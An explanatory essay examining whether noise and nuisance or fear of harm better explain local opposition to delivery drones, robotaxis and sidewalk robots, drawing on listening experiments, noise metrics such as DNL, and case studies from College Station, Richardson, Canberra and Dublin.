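# Nuisance and Danger as Causes of Opposition to Drones, Robotaxis and Sidewalk Robots

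## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Companies operate delivery drones, robotaxis and sidewalk delivery robots with little or no human steering in spaces that other people use, including roads, sidewalks and the air above back yards. These machines have drawn petitions, protests, lawsuits and local bans. Many of the complaints are about noise, lights at night or machines standing in people's way, rather than injury. One explanation for the opposition is that nuisance turns people against the machines more than danger does. The rival explanation is that people oppose them mainly out of fear.

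A typical complaint comes from Richardson, Texas, a suburb just north of Dallas, where Amazon flies delivery drones from a nearby distribution center. The Straits Times' *It's raining boxes* (2026) describes a family there who were in their backyard pool when they heard "an unnerving high-pitched hum" that grew louder as it approached. TechRadar's *'It is driving me crazy'* reports that other residents compare the sound to a swarm of bees, while Amazon describes it as "minimal and short-lived". By late September 2026 neighbors were protesting. *Richardson residents protest loud, low-flying Amazon delivery drones* (Rowe, 2026) lists their concerns as constant noise, low-altitude flights and regulators who do not step in. The noise is plainly a nuisance. Residents could object to the low flying as a nuisance too, or because they worry about something landing on the roof.

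### Two versions of the claim

The claim that nuisance matters more than danger is almost impossible to refute when stated loosely, because nearly every dispute involves some irritation and some fear. Two narrower versions of the claim can be tested.

One version of the claim is that, among people who live with a system, a person's annoyance explains their opposition better than their sense of risk does. A researcher can test this by asking the same residents how much the machines annoy them, how dangerous they think the machines are, and whether they want them gone, then checking which of the first two ratings better predicts the last answer when the other is held constant. If the risk rating predicts opposition just as well, the claim is false. The respondents have to be people who live with the machines. *How does the public feel about drone delivery?*, a page by Alphabet's drone company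 Wing, criticizes older polls because their respondents had never seen a drone delivery, and contrasts them with a survey in a Virginia town with a working service, where 87% felt positive. Wing has an obvious interest in that comparison, but the point about exposure is right.

The other version of the claim is about places, and holds that operators lose their permission to operate more often after nuisance than after harm. It could be tested by listing towns and recording what went wrong in each and whether the operator stayed.

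"More often" can refer to a count or a rate, and the two can give opposite answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 towns have noise complaints and 10 of them expel the operator, while 5 towns have a serious injury and 4 of them expel the operator. Nuisance then causes more expulsions than harm, 10 to 4, but a town with an injury is eight times as likely to expel the operator as a town with noise complaints (80% versus 10%). The count is useful for learning what ends most services, and the rate for learning the effect of a single bad event. Measuring the rate requires knowing about all the towns that had noise complaints but kept the service, which newspapers rarely cover.

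Some towns also act before anything has gone wrong. Kaye (2026) reports in *For Drone Deliveries in Flight* that Westborough, Massachusetts, and North Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, have moved to restrict or prohibit drone launch pads or operations, and that Portland, Oregon, will soon vote on an emergency moratorium. Amazon suspended its plans for a Portland launch site before any drone had flown from it. The opposition there was a response to expected nuisance or harm, and the moratorium's stated purpose, to prevent "public harm", fits both. Cases like these need a separate category, because otherwise the person counting could assign them to whichever cause they prefer.

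### The terms

A *nuisance* is a repeated everyday interference, such as noise, light or a blocked path, that falls short of injury. Courts have their own test for the word. For example, a group of robots from the delivery company Coco clogged a Chicago sidewalk at the end of August 2026. According to ABC11's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), several robots had rerouted at the same moment as they left their station for the day. Coco apologized for the inconvenience.

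*Danger* is the actual chance and severity of physical harm, which crash and injury records measure at least roughly. On November 20, 2026, an Amazon drone caught on utility lines in Huntington Woods, Michigan, and crashed into a residential garage. Kaye counts it among several delivery drone crashes under federal investigation. *Perceived risk* is how likely and severe people believe the harm to be, which can be much higher or lower than the actual danger.

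*Annoyance* is the disturbance a person reports from a source, usually as a rating on a numbered scale. It is a person's response to a nuisance, roughly as perceived risk is a person's judgment of a danger. Two neighbors under the same flight path can therefore give very different ratings.

A *bystander* is someone who encounters a system without having chosen to use it, like the runner in Chicago. The same person can be a customer one day and a bystander the next, which matters when a survey sorts people into users and non-users.

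*Social license* is the continuing acceptance of an activity by the people who live with it, which is separate from its legal permits. *Loss of license* means a refused or withdrawn permission, a court order, a ban, or an operator's departure under local pressure. A curfew or a cap on fleet size restricts an operator but does not count as a loss.

### Where social license comes from

The usual account traces the term "social license" to Jim Cooney, then director of international and public affairs at the mining company Placer Dome, who used it at a World Bank meeting in Washington in March 1997. As *The social license to operate* (2019) retells it, his point was that a mining company needs more than the legal license a government issues. Canadian Mining Hall of Fame's *Jim Cooney* credits him with introducing the term. Cooney's *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'*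 places its origin inside the industry, among companies trying to manage the political and social risks around their projects. Opponents of mines later adopted the term and turned it into a principle.

The date is wrong, though, or at least the inventor is. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, found the exact phrase in a 1996 doctoral thesis on education, a June 1996 speech by a Shell director and an August 1996 newspaper article about an Australian bank. All three used it as if it were already familiar. A British inquiry into the future of business, which ran from 1993 to 1995, had used "licence to operate" in the same sense. The official who ran that inquiry recalled hearing of the idea in 1992 from a former BP managing director, who said it was common in the extractive industries. So the phrase may well have come from mining and oil,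 though nobody has identified who coined it.

Vanclay also warns that social license is a metaphor and that nobody should try to measure it. Vanclay further cautions against taking a lack of protest as evidence that a community has granted a license, although open protest does show that one is missing.

The claim about places avoids the first warning because it counts losses, which are dated events, and does not score acceptance. The second warning is harder to avoid, because a town where the operator stays may be content, resigned, or without any legal means to object. TechSpot's *Amazon's delivery drones are annoying an entire Texas neighborhood* (2026) adds in its headline that "there's nothing they can do about it". The Federal Aviation Administration has authority over US airspace and aircraft, and Kaye found that officials in some places defer to it.

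This probably makes a count of losses understate how much nuisance matters. An agency with the power to ground an aircraft or suspend a driverless car usually has safety as its main job, so harm leads to a lost license more directly than noise does. But the count can also understate danger, because cities that cannot regulate flight can still regulate land. A council whose residents fear falling drones may write a zoning rule about launch pads, and the record will look like a complaint about the neighborhood's character.

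### Slovic and the case for fear

The strongest reason to expect fear to cause more opposition than nuisance does comes from *Perception of Risk* (*Science*, 1987), in which the American psychologist Paul Slovic summarized a decade of work. Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on many scales, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether scientists understand it, and how many people it could kill at once. Groups of ratings rose and fell together, and factor analysis, a statistical technique, reduced most of them to two dimensions.

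*Dread* combines lack of control, gut horror, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences, and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. *Unknown risk* is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to show their harm. Nuclear power scored high on both. Laypeople judged hazards that scored higher on dread to be riskier and wanted them regulated more strictly. Experts' judgments followed expected annual deaths much more closely. Slovic also argued that an accident that kills nobody can do enormous damage to a technology if people take it as a signal that the system is not understood.

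The theory would rate drones, robotaxis and sidewalk robots high on unfamiliarity and somewhere in the middle on dread, closer to a neighbor's chemical tank than to nuclear power. They are new, bystanders have no control over them, and the benefits go largely to other people, but a drone carrying a small package cannot kill a thousand people.

The unfamiliarity and annoyance explanations predict different patterns of opposition. If unfamiliarity is the main cause, opposition should peak around a system's arrival, fade as people get used to it, and jump after an accident, even one in another city. If annoyance is the main cause, opposition should rise with the number of flights or cars per day, be strongest on the nearest streets, and change little in response to news from elsewhere. It should also fade little over time, since later flights are as loud as the first.

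The accounts overlap in one area. Lack of control and unfair distribution are part of Slovic's concept of dread, and they are also among the *non-acoustic factors* that make a given level of noise more annoying. Vanclay also ties a missing social license to an unfair spread of costs and benefits. A resident's complaint that "they make the money and I get the noise" is therefore evidence for all three accounts and doesn't help distinguish between them.

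### The machines, and who pays for them

A delivery drone is a small electric aircraft that flies itself from a warehouse or store to a customer's home, leaves a package and returns. Amazon said in October 2026 that it had 16 active sites in the United States, and it planned to reach 500 cities and towns by the end of the year. Wing and Walmart offer drone delivery to more than 3 million customers and are working toward more than 270 stores (Compton, 2026, *Walmart expands drone delivery to 2 major US cities*). Wing announced that it had made well over one million commercial deliveries by June (sUAS News, 2026, *Wing and Walmart name seven new markets for drone delivery service*). Zipline, Walmart's other drone partner, runs 21 sites with the retailer in Texas and Arkansas and will add 300 (Daily Voice, 2026, *Walmart Increasing Drone Deliveries To Hundreds Of New Locations*). A $1.5 billion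 funding round gives Zipline the money to expand (Dina, 2026, *Zipline nearly triples its value to $21.5bn as Walmart adds 300 sites*).

Customers get their orders quickly, and the public may get cleaner air, since electric drones can make small deliveries less polluting (Liu, 2026, *Drone delivery could cut pollution. Can communities live with the noise?*). The people under the flight paths get the noise, and some hear much more of it than others. Amazon's Richardson drones serve a 7.5-mile area. If that is a radius, the area covers about 177 square miles, so the deliveries are spread thin. But every flight starts and ends at the same building, so a family beside the warehouse hears a share of the flights for everyone's orders, far more than a customer who hears a drone when an order arrives.

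A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. The biggest American operator is Waymo, which, like Wing, belongs to Alphabet. It has about 4,000 vehicles and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). State data show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Riders benefit, and so does everyone else on the road if the cars crash less than human drivers do. But on nearly half of the miles Waymo drives in the state, the cars share the street with other road users while carrying no passenger.

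Sidewalk robots are wheeled lockers that carry food from restaurants to nearby customers. Serve Robotics (2026) says it has deployed more than 2,000 since 2021 and supports delivery for more than 4,000 restaurants. However, an average of only 792 robots, including indoor robots in hospitals, made deliveries in the second quarter of 2026, down from 812 in the first. Coco has built more than 1,000 robots and entered Britain in October 2026, starting in London, with Milton Keynes, Leeds, Stockton-on-Tees and Nottingham to follow (Musa, 2026, *Coco appoints Tyred as UK partner for delivery robot fleet operations*).

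Restaurants, delivery apps and customers benefit from sidewalk robots, and pedestrians give up some of the sidewalk. According to Serve's accounts, advertising made up nearly half of its food delivery revenue in the second quarter. If those ads appear on the robots, pedestrians are also being advertised to.

### Where nuisance and danger run together

The same action by a robot can be a nuisance to one person and a danger to another. When a sidewalk robot stops on a narrow stretch of pavement, a jogger can step around it, but a wheelchair user who cannot get past has to wait, turn back, or go into the road with the cars. If the wheelchair user takes the road and no car hits them, the danger will not appear in injury records. *My pavements are not for sale*, by the British walking charity Living Streets, does not try to separate nuisance from danger. It reports people's fear that robots will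 collide with them alongside the worry that robots will discourage them from leaving home, and most Britons in the poll it cites expect trouble for blind and disabled pedestrians.

A robotaxi that stops in the middle of a street for two minutes irritates the driver behind it. If it blocks a fire engine for the same two minutes, someone several blocks away could die. Crash statistics would miss this death because there was no collision, and proving that the delay caused it would require knowing how the fire would have gone if the crew had started earlier. If the city then suspends the service, officials will correctly cite public safety, but the same kind of obstruction had probably been annoying drivers for months. A fair way to classify such a case is to look at what the city was doing before the fire engine was blocked. If it had ignored a long run of ordinary blockages, danger caused the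 suspension. If it was already drafting a restriction, nuisance started the push to restrict the service and the fire engine's delay led the city to act.

Noise that frightens is the hardest of the three, because annoyance and fear mix within one person. The hum over the pool in Richardson was "unnerving", which is neither quite annoyance nor quite fear. Suppose that fear of the drone makes its sound more annoying, and that the annoyance then leads the resident to sign a petition. In a statistical model with both ratings, annoyance would predict the signature and fear would add little, because fear acted through annoyance. The claim about people would pass its test even though the rival explanation was correct. The reverse can also happen. A resident worn down by dozens of flights a day may start to worry that a drone will come through the roof, and report a high perceived risk that began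 as irritation.

Events that change either nuisance or danger, but not both, are a better test than a single survey, which cannot separate the two however good its questions are. Fitting quieter propellers, for example, cuts an operator's noise without changing its crash record. A distant crash changes the record but not the local noise, so if complaints in Richardson rose in the days after the drone hit the garage in Michigan, with flights unchanged, that would be evidence that fear contributes to opposition.

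## How drone noise becomes annoyance

Quieter propellers are a good test of the nuisance explanation only if the sound itself annoys people, not just the thought of a machine overhead. Laboratory listening studies can check this by playing recordings to people who have no drone above them that could fall. Listeners in these studies still found the drone sounds annoying.

### From the rotor to the ear

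Each time a propeller blade passes, it sends out a pulse of pressure. A propeller with two blades turning at 6,000 revolutions per minute sends out 200 pulses a second (2 × 6,000 ÷ 60), which people hear as a 200 Hz tone, close to the G below middle C. Engineers call this rate the *blade-passing frequency*. The pulses are sharper than a smooth wave, so the tone has overtones at 400 Hz, 600 Hz and higher. Small drones tend to hum higher than big ones because small propellers have to spin faster. Lotinga, Green and Torija (2025), in *Human perception and response to sound from unmanned aircraft systems*, found a blade-passing frequency of about 150 Hz in a 2 kg drone and about 70 Hz in a 60 kg one.

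*Quantification of the Psychoacoustic Effect of Noise from Small Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Hui, Kingan and colleagues, 2021) lists the main sources of the other sounds that accompany these tones. A rotor produces more tones when a neighboring rotor or the drone's body makes the airflow into it uneven. Turbulence along the blades makes a high-frequency hiss, and the electric motors add a whine.

A drone's pitch also varies, because the drone stays level by speeding up some rotors and slowing others. *Drone Noise Emission Characteristics and Noise Effects on Humans* (Schäffer, Pieren and colleagues, 2021) reports that the tones of a hovering quadcopter came in pairs at slightly different frequencies, which suggests that its four propellers were running in two groups. Two tones that close together interfere. At 200 Hz and 203 Hz, for example, the sound swells and fades three times a second.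 The pitch is even less steady during descent, because the drone sinks slowly through disturbed air and its rotor speeds vary strongly.

Traffic noise, by contrast, is mostly a low, broad rumble with no definite pitch. Sounds hide each other best when they are close in frequency, so the rumble covers a drone's low hum better than its overtones and whine. According to *Drone delivery hubs hit an acoustic limit* (O'Shei, 2026), which summarizes journalist David Berreby's 2026 reporting for IEEE Spectrum, residents near drone hubs in places like Baton Rouge find that the hum does not blend into the neighborhood, and the whine of changing motor speeds at takeoff and landing stands out far more than a delivery van.

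### Measuring the sound

Decibels are logarithmic. Adding 3 dB means about twice the sound energy, and adding 10 dB means ten times the energy, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud. *A-weighting* adjusts a measurement for the ear's uneven sensitivity, mostly by discounting low frequencies. It takes about 19 dB off a 100 Hz tone and 11 dB off a 200 Hz tone, and leaves sounds between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz almost unchanged. It therefore partly accounts for the difference in pitch between a drone and a truck, but it doesn't account for tones, so a whine and a hiss with the same A-weighted energy get the same number.

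*Sound exposure level* (SEL) describes a whole event, such as a flyover, as if all its A-weighted energy arrived in one second. A drone that holds a steady 60 dB for ten seconds has an SEL of 70 dB. Doubling the duration of a sound raises its SEL as much as doubling its intensity. If a drone flies over at twice the height, its peak level falls by about 6 dB, but it takes twice as long to pass, so its SEL falls by only about 3 dB.

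### What listeners reported

In 2017 Andrew Christian and Randolph Cabell of NASA published the first listening experiment on drone noise. They played 38 people recordings of passing road vehicles and of four multirotor drones flying straight and level at various heights, at 5 or 10 meters per second. The listeners rated how annoying each recording was. According to Schäffer and colleagues, a drone was on average as annoying as a road vehicle with a sound exposure level 5.6 dB higher, which is about 3.6 times the sound energy.

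Fear of drones does not explain this gap well, because Christian and Cabell apparently did not tell the listeners what they were hearing, and very few recognized the sounds as drones.

The drones' slowness is a better explanation. They were slower and farther away than the road vehicles, so their sounds lasted longer, and listeners commonly said they rated sounds that seemed to "loiter" as more annoying. Ratings for a drone flying at 5 meters per second did not change between heights of 20 and 100 meters, even though the SEL differed by up to 8 dB. Schäffer and colleagues think a penalty for loitering might account for most of the gap between drones and road vehicles. An operator can fly a slow drone faster without new hardware, but fixing an unpleasant rotor sound requires a new rotor.

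Schäffer and colleagues searched for every study of how drone noise affects people. From 1,208 search results and a few other sources, they found eight studies, none of them a survey of people living near drones. Those that tested people had only 25 to 50 listeners each. They concluded that drones are substantially more annoying than road traffic or aircraft at the same sound level, but the size of the difference is much less certain. An experiment by Gwak, Han and Lee found that hovering drones were as annoying as a departing jet that was 4 to 10 dB louder. Aircraft noise is more annoying than road noise at the same level, so the gap between drones and jets should be smaller than the gap between drones and cars, but it wasn't. Schäffer and colleagues suspect that laboratory listeners rate each sound against the others in the session, which would make the two gaps impossible to compare.

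The annoyance a drone causes depends heavily on its surroundings. Torija, Li and Self (2019), in *Effects of a Hovering Unmanned Aerial Vehicle on Urban Soundscapes Perception*, recorded seven places in Southampton, England, some beside busy roads and one in a park with birds and a stream. They added the same drone sound, at 65 dB, to each recording and had 30 people rate the results from 0 to 10, once with sound only and once in a virtual reality headset. The drone made little difference beside heavy traffic, but where there was little traffic it raised annoyance, in one case from 2.3 to 6.8.

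Part of that jump comes from the increase in loudness. Adding a 65 dB drone to a 55 dB park brings the total to 65.4 dB, more than ten times the original sound energy, while adding it to a 70 dB roadside brings the total to only 71.2 dB. But with the drone present, annoyance hardly changed across that 6 dB range of totals, so the listeners seem to have been rating the drone more than the overall noise. The drone sound was also a little artificial, because Torija and colleagues clamped the drone to a stand and ran it at full power, which would make a free drone climb rather than hover.

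Lotinga and colleagues ran a more elaborate version with 42 listeners in a booth with 16 loudspeakers. They mixed takeoffs, landings and flybys by three drones, weighing 2, 6 and 60 kg, into the sound of a busy street (58 dB) or a calm park (52 dB). On the street, fewer than 20% of listeners noticed a drone whose average level was 10 dB below the background, which is a tenth of the background's sound energy. In the park, more than half noticed a drone at the same relative level.

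In the park, each extra 6 dB of drone sound added about one point to the annoyance rating, while on the street the same increase added less than half a point until the drone reached its loudest setting. The street was still more annoying overall, with or without a drone. Takeoffs and landings were slightly more annoying than flybys, and the smallest drone was slightly more annoying than the other two at the same sound level. Lotinga and colleagues suggest this was because the small drone had stronger tones and a sharper sound.

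The researchers also tested the number of flights by playing listeners 75-second clips of the park with one, three, five or nine flybys. They made each flyby quieter as the number rose, so that every clip in a set had the same total drone sound energy. Listeners still rated three flybys about one point more annoying than one, so they were responding to more than total energy. The ratings mostly leveled off somewhere between three and five flybys, or 2.4 to 4 a minute, although at the louder of two settings nine flybys were still slightly more annoying than five.

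### What a daily average hides

Regulators want one number for a whole day. American aviation uses the day-night average sound level (DNL). For a series of identical flights, the formula is:

DNL = SEL + 10 log₁₀(day flights + 10 × night flights) − 49.4

The logarithm term accounts for the energy of all the flights, counting each one between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. as ten. Subtracting 49.4 averages the total over the 86,400 seconds in a day, since 10 log₁₀(86,400) is 49.4.

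In 2024 Amazon proposed raising its drone flights in College Station, Texas, from 200 to 469 a day (Fortune, 2024). If someone hears all 469 flights, each with an SEL of 70 dB and none at night, the DNL is 70 + 26.7 − 49.4, or about 47 dB.

| Daytime flights heard, at an assumed SEL of 70 dB | DNL | Average gap over 15 daytime hours |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 43.6 dB | 4.5 minutes |
| 469 | 47.3 dB | 1.9 minutes |
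| 938 (each of the 469 heard going out and coming back) | 50.3 dB | 58 seconds |
| 27,300 | 65 dB | 2 seconds |

The last row is there because of the Federal Aviation Administration's threshold for significant noise. The FAA's *Final Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* (2022) covered the original 200 flights a day. Order 1050.1F, the agency's general rules at the time, counted extra noise as significant only if it raised the DNL at a home or other noise-sensitive place by at least 1.5 dB, to 65 dB or more. At an SEL of 70 dB, drones alone would reach 65 dB only if one passed every two seconds all day. Adding the 5.6 dB gap from the NASA experiment, as a penalty for sounding like a drone, brings the 469 flights to 53 dB, still 12 dB short. A better measure of drone sound would therefore not have changed the finding unless the threshold changed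 too.

The DNL average obscures the number of flights more than anything else. A day with 469 drone passes at an SEL of 70 dB has about the same DNL as a day with five passes at 90 dB, but few people would find the two equally annoying. The drone sound lasts perhaps ten seconds and returns about every two minutes, and the gaps lower the average without giving residents a quiet afternoon. One College Station resident described the sound to CNBC as "a fly coming by your ear over and over". In Lotinga and colleagues' experiment, ratings leveled off only at a higher rate of flights, so extra flights would probably still make things worse.

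How often people hear delivery drones depends on how close they live to the launch site. The FAA described the College Station overflights as "infrequent" and "occasional". That may be fair for a park two or three miles away, since deliveries spread out within a 3.73-mile radius. But the site has four launch pads, each able to support five flights an hour, so people in a house next to it could hear a drone leave every three minutes.

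If an operator flies five days a week, averaging over the whole week lowers the average noise level by another 1.5 dB, though the working days are no quieter.

Because DNL gives night flights extra weight, moving just 47 of the 469 flights to the night would raise it from 47 to 50 dB. This could matter in Arizona, where Zipline wants to make up to 130,000 deliveries a day and operate around the clock (McNabb, 2026, *Zipline Proposes Up to 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries in Arizona*).

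Residents tend to count flights. Liu reports that Jonathan Pace of Richardson bought a Bluetooth drone tracker and used it to measure how often Amazon's drones flew over the house and how low. The day-night average sound level (DNL) combines these two quantities into one number, so neither the frequency of flights nor their height can be recovered from it.

### Fear and other non-acoustic factors

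In 1999 the Dutch researchers Henk Miedema and Henk Vos reanalyzed the original data from many earlier surveys of transportation noise to find out why people exposed to the same noise level differ so much in how annoyed they say they are. They found that fear of the noise source and sensitivity to noise both had large effects. Demographic differences mattered much less, and most were equivalent to a change of only 1 or 2 dB in noise level.

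The survey results support the idea that fear of a crash makes a drone's hum more annoying, and that an annoyance rating therefore partly measures fear. But each survey was taken at one time, so the data can't show whether the fear or the annoyance came first.

Surveys like these usually estimate the noise outside a house, so an apparent effect of attitude could partly be an error in measuring the sound. *Short-Term Annoyance Due to Night-Time Road, Railway, and Air Traffic Noise* (Weidenfeld, Sanok and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by placing microphones beside the beds of 40 people living on suburban streets around Cologne and Bonn. Each morning, the participants reported how annoyed they were by the night's traffic. Annoyance rose with both the average sound level and the number of vehicles. Even with the sound measured at the bedside, adding non-acoustic factors, such as whether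 people considered road transport necessary and acceptable, improved the prediction of annoyance considerably. The participants were healthy sleepers and were not annoyed at all on half the mornings, so the study covered fairly mild conditions.

The evidence that attitude affects annoyance is weaker for drones. Lotinga and colleagues found that listeners who supported new kinds of air transport rated the sounds in their experiment 0.7 to 1.3 points less annoying than other listeners did, and they conclude that good communication with communities could be valuable. But they asked about attitudes after the listening. Someone who had just spent an hour being irritated by drone recordings might well have become less supportive, in which case the annoyance caused the attitude. Asking beforehand would have avoided this problem, but it would also have revealed that the experiment was about drones.

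Noise sensitivity had little effect in the same experiment, although it matters a lot in surveys of people who live with noise. Lotinga and colleagues infer that it affects long-term annoyance more than momentary reactions. If so, laboratory experiments probably understate the effects of other personal differences too, including fear, since a recorded drone poses no physical danger to listeners.

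Knowing what a drone is for could also change how people respond to its noise. People accept drones used for rescue or public safety much more readily than commercial ones, but according to Schäffer and colleagues, none of the experiments they reviewed reported what the listeners had been told. They also cite a survey in which people worried less about drone noise than about crime and privacy, but those who had heard a drone worried more about noise than those who hadn't.

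To separate fear from nuisance, researchers would need to measure the sound each resident hears as well as ask about annoyance. If opposition rises with the measured noise and the number of flights, the nuisance explanation is well supported. If opposition rises with annoyance but annoyance hardly rises with the noise, fear or dislike of the company is probably increasing both annoyance and opposition.

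### Which remedies work

According to Axios' *Drone delivery's next challenge* (2026), Amazon, Wing and Zipline have designed their drones very differently, and the differences will affect how much people on the ground hear. Experiments have at least partly tested some of the available remedies.

Quieter rotors have had mixed results in reducing annoyance. Hui and colleagues had 37 people rate the same small drone with its standard propellers and with a set sold as low-noise, and people found the low-noise set slightly more annoying. In another comparison, a tiny drone was nearly 6 dB quieter than a larger one when hovering at 10 meters, but people found the two about equally annoying. Changing the character of the sound looks more promising than only reducing its volume. Gwak, Han and Lee made drone recordings less unpleasant by digitally reducing their sharpness and fluctuation, though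 a real rotor would have to do this while lifting a package. Schäffer and colleagues mention an Australian delivery trial with drones redesigned for lower noise and weaker tones, which drew only a few noise complaints over thousands of deliveries. That is encouraging, but without a comparison group it's unclear how much the redesign contributed.

**Height.** Flying higher reduces annoyance less than the physics suggests. Torija and Nicholls (2022), in *Investigation of Metrics for Assessing Human Response to Drone Noise*, had 49 people rate 44 drone recordings online. On a scale from 0 to 1, the annoyance of a flyover fell from about 0.5 at 20 meters to 0.4 at 60 meters, although tripling the distance should cut the peak level by about 9.5 dB. Loudness fell faster than annoyance. Torija and Nicholls suggest that perceived safety might be one reason, but that seems unlikely for people listening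 through headphones at home. The real benefit could be even smaller, because the four-second clips left out the extra time that a higher drone takes to pass. Christian and Cabell found no benefit between 20 and 100 meters.

Zipline's drones lower the package on a line instead of descending into the yard. Scientific American's *Drone delivery has reached America’s backyards* says a reporter at a simulated backyard heard "barely a whir of propeller noise". But the drone has to hover while it lowers the package, and listeners dislike drones that loiter. A field test could show whether the extra distance reduces annoyance more than the extra hovering time increases it.

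**Routes.** Torija and colleagues suggest flying drones along busy roads, where traffic would partly mask their noise. Their results support this, and so do Lotinga and colleagues' if the aim is to limit the annoyance drones add. The case is weaker if the aim is to limit total annoyance, because people beside busy roads already have the worst noise. Lotinga and colleagues would recommend such routes only if the drones fly high enough not to make the street any louder.

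Splitting flights evenly among four routes cuts the DNL under each by 6 dB but puts drones over about four times as many homes. None of these experiments shows whether a neighborhood would prefer this to a single route. Splitting the flights also doesn't reduce noise for people next to the launch site, where all the routes meet.

Reducing the number of flights has the clearest support as a way to reduce annoyance. In Lotinga and colleagues' experiment, going from three flybys to one lowered annoyance by about a point even when the total sound energy stayed the same. In the calm park, a 6 dB cut in level had about the same effect. Halving the number of real flights would also halve the sound energy, which lowers the DNL by only 3 dB. The benefit should therefore be larger than the DNL implies, unless flights are so frequent that people hear them as constant.

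Operators also have the least reason to choose this remedy, since a launch site needs many deliveries to pay for itself. O'Shei expects noise complaints and local zoning caps to limit the number of drones long before the FAA does.

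## Where drone delivery lost its sites and where it kept them

Cutting the number of flights is the best-supported way to make drones less annoying. But in College Station, Texas, a university city of about 125,000 people, Amazon asked permission to more than double its flights there.

### College Station, Texas

Amazon started delivering there in late 2022. In 2024 it asked the FAA for permission to increase its flights from 200 a day to 469, and to fly 365 days a year instead of 260 and from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. instead of only in daylight. The delivery area would also have grown from 43.7 to 174 square miles, according to FLYING Magazine's *Texans Push Back on Amazon’s Proposed Drone Delivery Expansion*.

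The plan would have raised the yearly maximum from 52,000 flights to about 171,000, over an area four times as large. Deliveries per square mile would therefore have fallen by about 17%, but households next to the launch site could have heard 3.3 times as many takeoffs and landings.

Neighbors of the building led the opposition. Brad Marquardt of Brookwater Circle told the city council in February 2024 that the drones sounded like "a flying chainsaw" and had turned a quiet residential area into an industrial zone. About 150 comments opposed Amazon's request, according to DroneXL, a drone news site that drew on reporting by WIRED. The FAA typically gets fewer than three critical comments on a drone site, but 150 is still only about one for every 830 residents.

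The mayor, John Nichols (2024), wrote to the FAA on July 11 on behalf of the council. He asked the FAA to delay the extra flights, days and hours until Amazon had done more about the noise, not to reject the request, as FLYING Magazine reported. The city supported Amazon's switch to the MK30, a new drone that it understood to be 40% quieter. Nichols cited the noise, residents' enjoyment of their property, and zoning meant for businesses compatible with nearby homes.

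Nichols did not mention crashes, but this is weaker evidence for the nuisance explanation than it looks, because the letter was a comment on an environmental assessment. Noise is a standard topic in these assessments, and someone worried mainly about falling drones would have had less reason to raise that concern there.

The FAA decided that the residents' objections were "meritless or outside its purview" and that the expansion would have no significant environmental impact. Even so, an Amazon executive told residents on a Zoom call that the company would not renew its lease on the site and planned to move by October 2025, according to Fortune's *Amazon's delivery drones are too loud for the residents* (2024).

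Local pressure is the best explanation for Amazon's decision to leave its College Station site. Amazon does close sites for purely commercial reasons, and it had shut its other early launch market, Lockeford, California, in April 2024 after a disappointing first year or so. But in College Station it had just added prescription medicines to the service and was asking for more than three times as many flights a year, which suggests it planned to stay. The opposition was to the location more than the service. City officials suggested other places Amazon could move to, including a mall about four miles up the highway. Mark Smith, a retired engineer who compared the drones to a leaf blower running all day, told WIRED that drone delivery should not be banned but "shouldn't mess up the peace in the neighborhood".

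Amazon introduced the quieter MK30 drone in College Station in November 2024, and some residents reported that they could no longer hear it indoors with the windows closed. In January 2025, Amazon grounded its whole fleet after two MK30s crashed during tests in Oregon, although the company described the grounding as a software update. That left only about two months to see whether a quieter drone reduced opposition, which would have helped separate nuisance from fear as causes.

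### Canberra and Richardson

Like Amazon in College Station, Wing had earlier given up a neighborhood without the city banning drones. Its delivery trial in Bonython, a suburb of Canberra, Australia, drew noise complaints, and the territory's Legislative Assembly held an inquiry into drone delivery in 2019. Wing left Bonython and opened a regular service in the north of the city. Canberra residents compared the sound to swarms of bees and constant lawnmowers, according to DroneXL. People in Texas later described it in very similar terms.

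In Richardson, protest has not stopped the flights. *Amazon delivery drone noise sparks resident revolt in Texas* (Schlosser, 2026) described residents near the Amazon warehouse as bearing the brunt of the company's expansion, and the New York Times and NBC's *Today* show both covered the story in the same week of September. Amazon probably has more to lose by leaving Richardson than it did in College Station. The Richardson drones fly from a major fulfillment center, which Amazon cannot relocate to a mall. In College Station, its lease was also about to end, which made leaving cheaper.

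### Dublin

The longest fight over drone delivery took place in the western suburbs of Dublin. Manna, an Irish company, started flying there in February 2024, mostly in the Dublin 15 postal district. Its drones cruised at about 65 meters, hovered at about 14 meters over the customer's garden, and lowered the package to the ground.

Manna tended to open a hub first and ask for planning permission afterward. Irish law allows this through *retention permission*, an approval for something that already exists. Fingal County Council, which covers Dublin 15, rejected a hub in Clonsilla in 2024 and another in Castleknock in 2025, and Manna had to dismantle both, according to the Irish Examiner's *Manna refused permission to retain its Dublin drone delivery hub*. On May 19, 2026, the council refused a third, in the Coolmine industrial estate. On June 16, Dún Laoghaire-Rathdown County Council refused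 a hub planned behind a church in Dundrum, in the south of the city, where opponents had also objected to the noise.

The Coolmine hub had few flights. Dublin Inquirer's *Fingal refuses Manna permission to continue flying drones from base in Coolmine* reports that the hub averaged 26 flights on Saturdays, its busiest day, and never exceeded 42. Over its opening hours of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., 26 flights is about one every 28 minutes. College Station's limit was nearly eight times Coolmine's Saturday average.

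Residents also heard drones from Manna's larger hub at nearby Blanchardstown Shopping Centre. Manna made about 90,000 deliveries in the area between February 2024 and June 2026, or roughly 105 a day, so Coolmine accounted for at most about a quarter of them. This helps explain why Paul Bohan of Coolmine told The Irish Times that the flights "seemed to be nonstop over our house". He and Sharon Bohan had abandoned a family barbecue the weekend before the service stopped.

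Residents also complained about the timing of flights. Greg and Bozena Dubiel wrote to the council that deliveries increased on weekends and evenings in good weather, when people want to use their gardens. Manna's own figures support this, at least for Saturdays. A daily average does not show whether flights come when people are outdoors.

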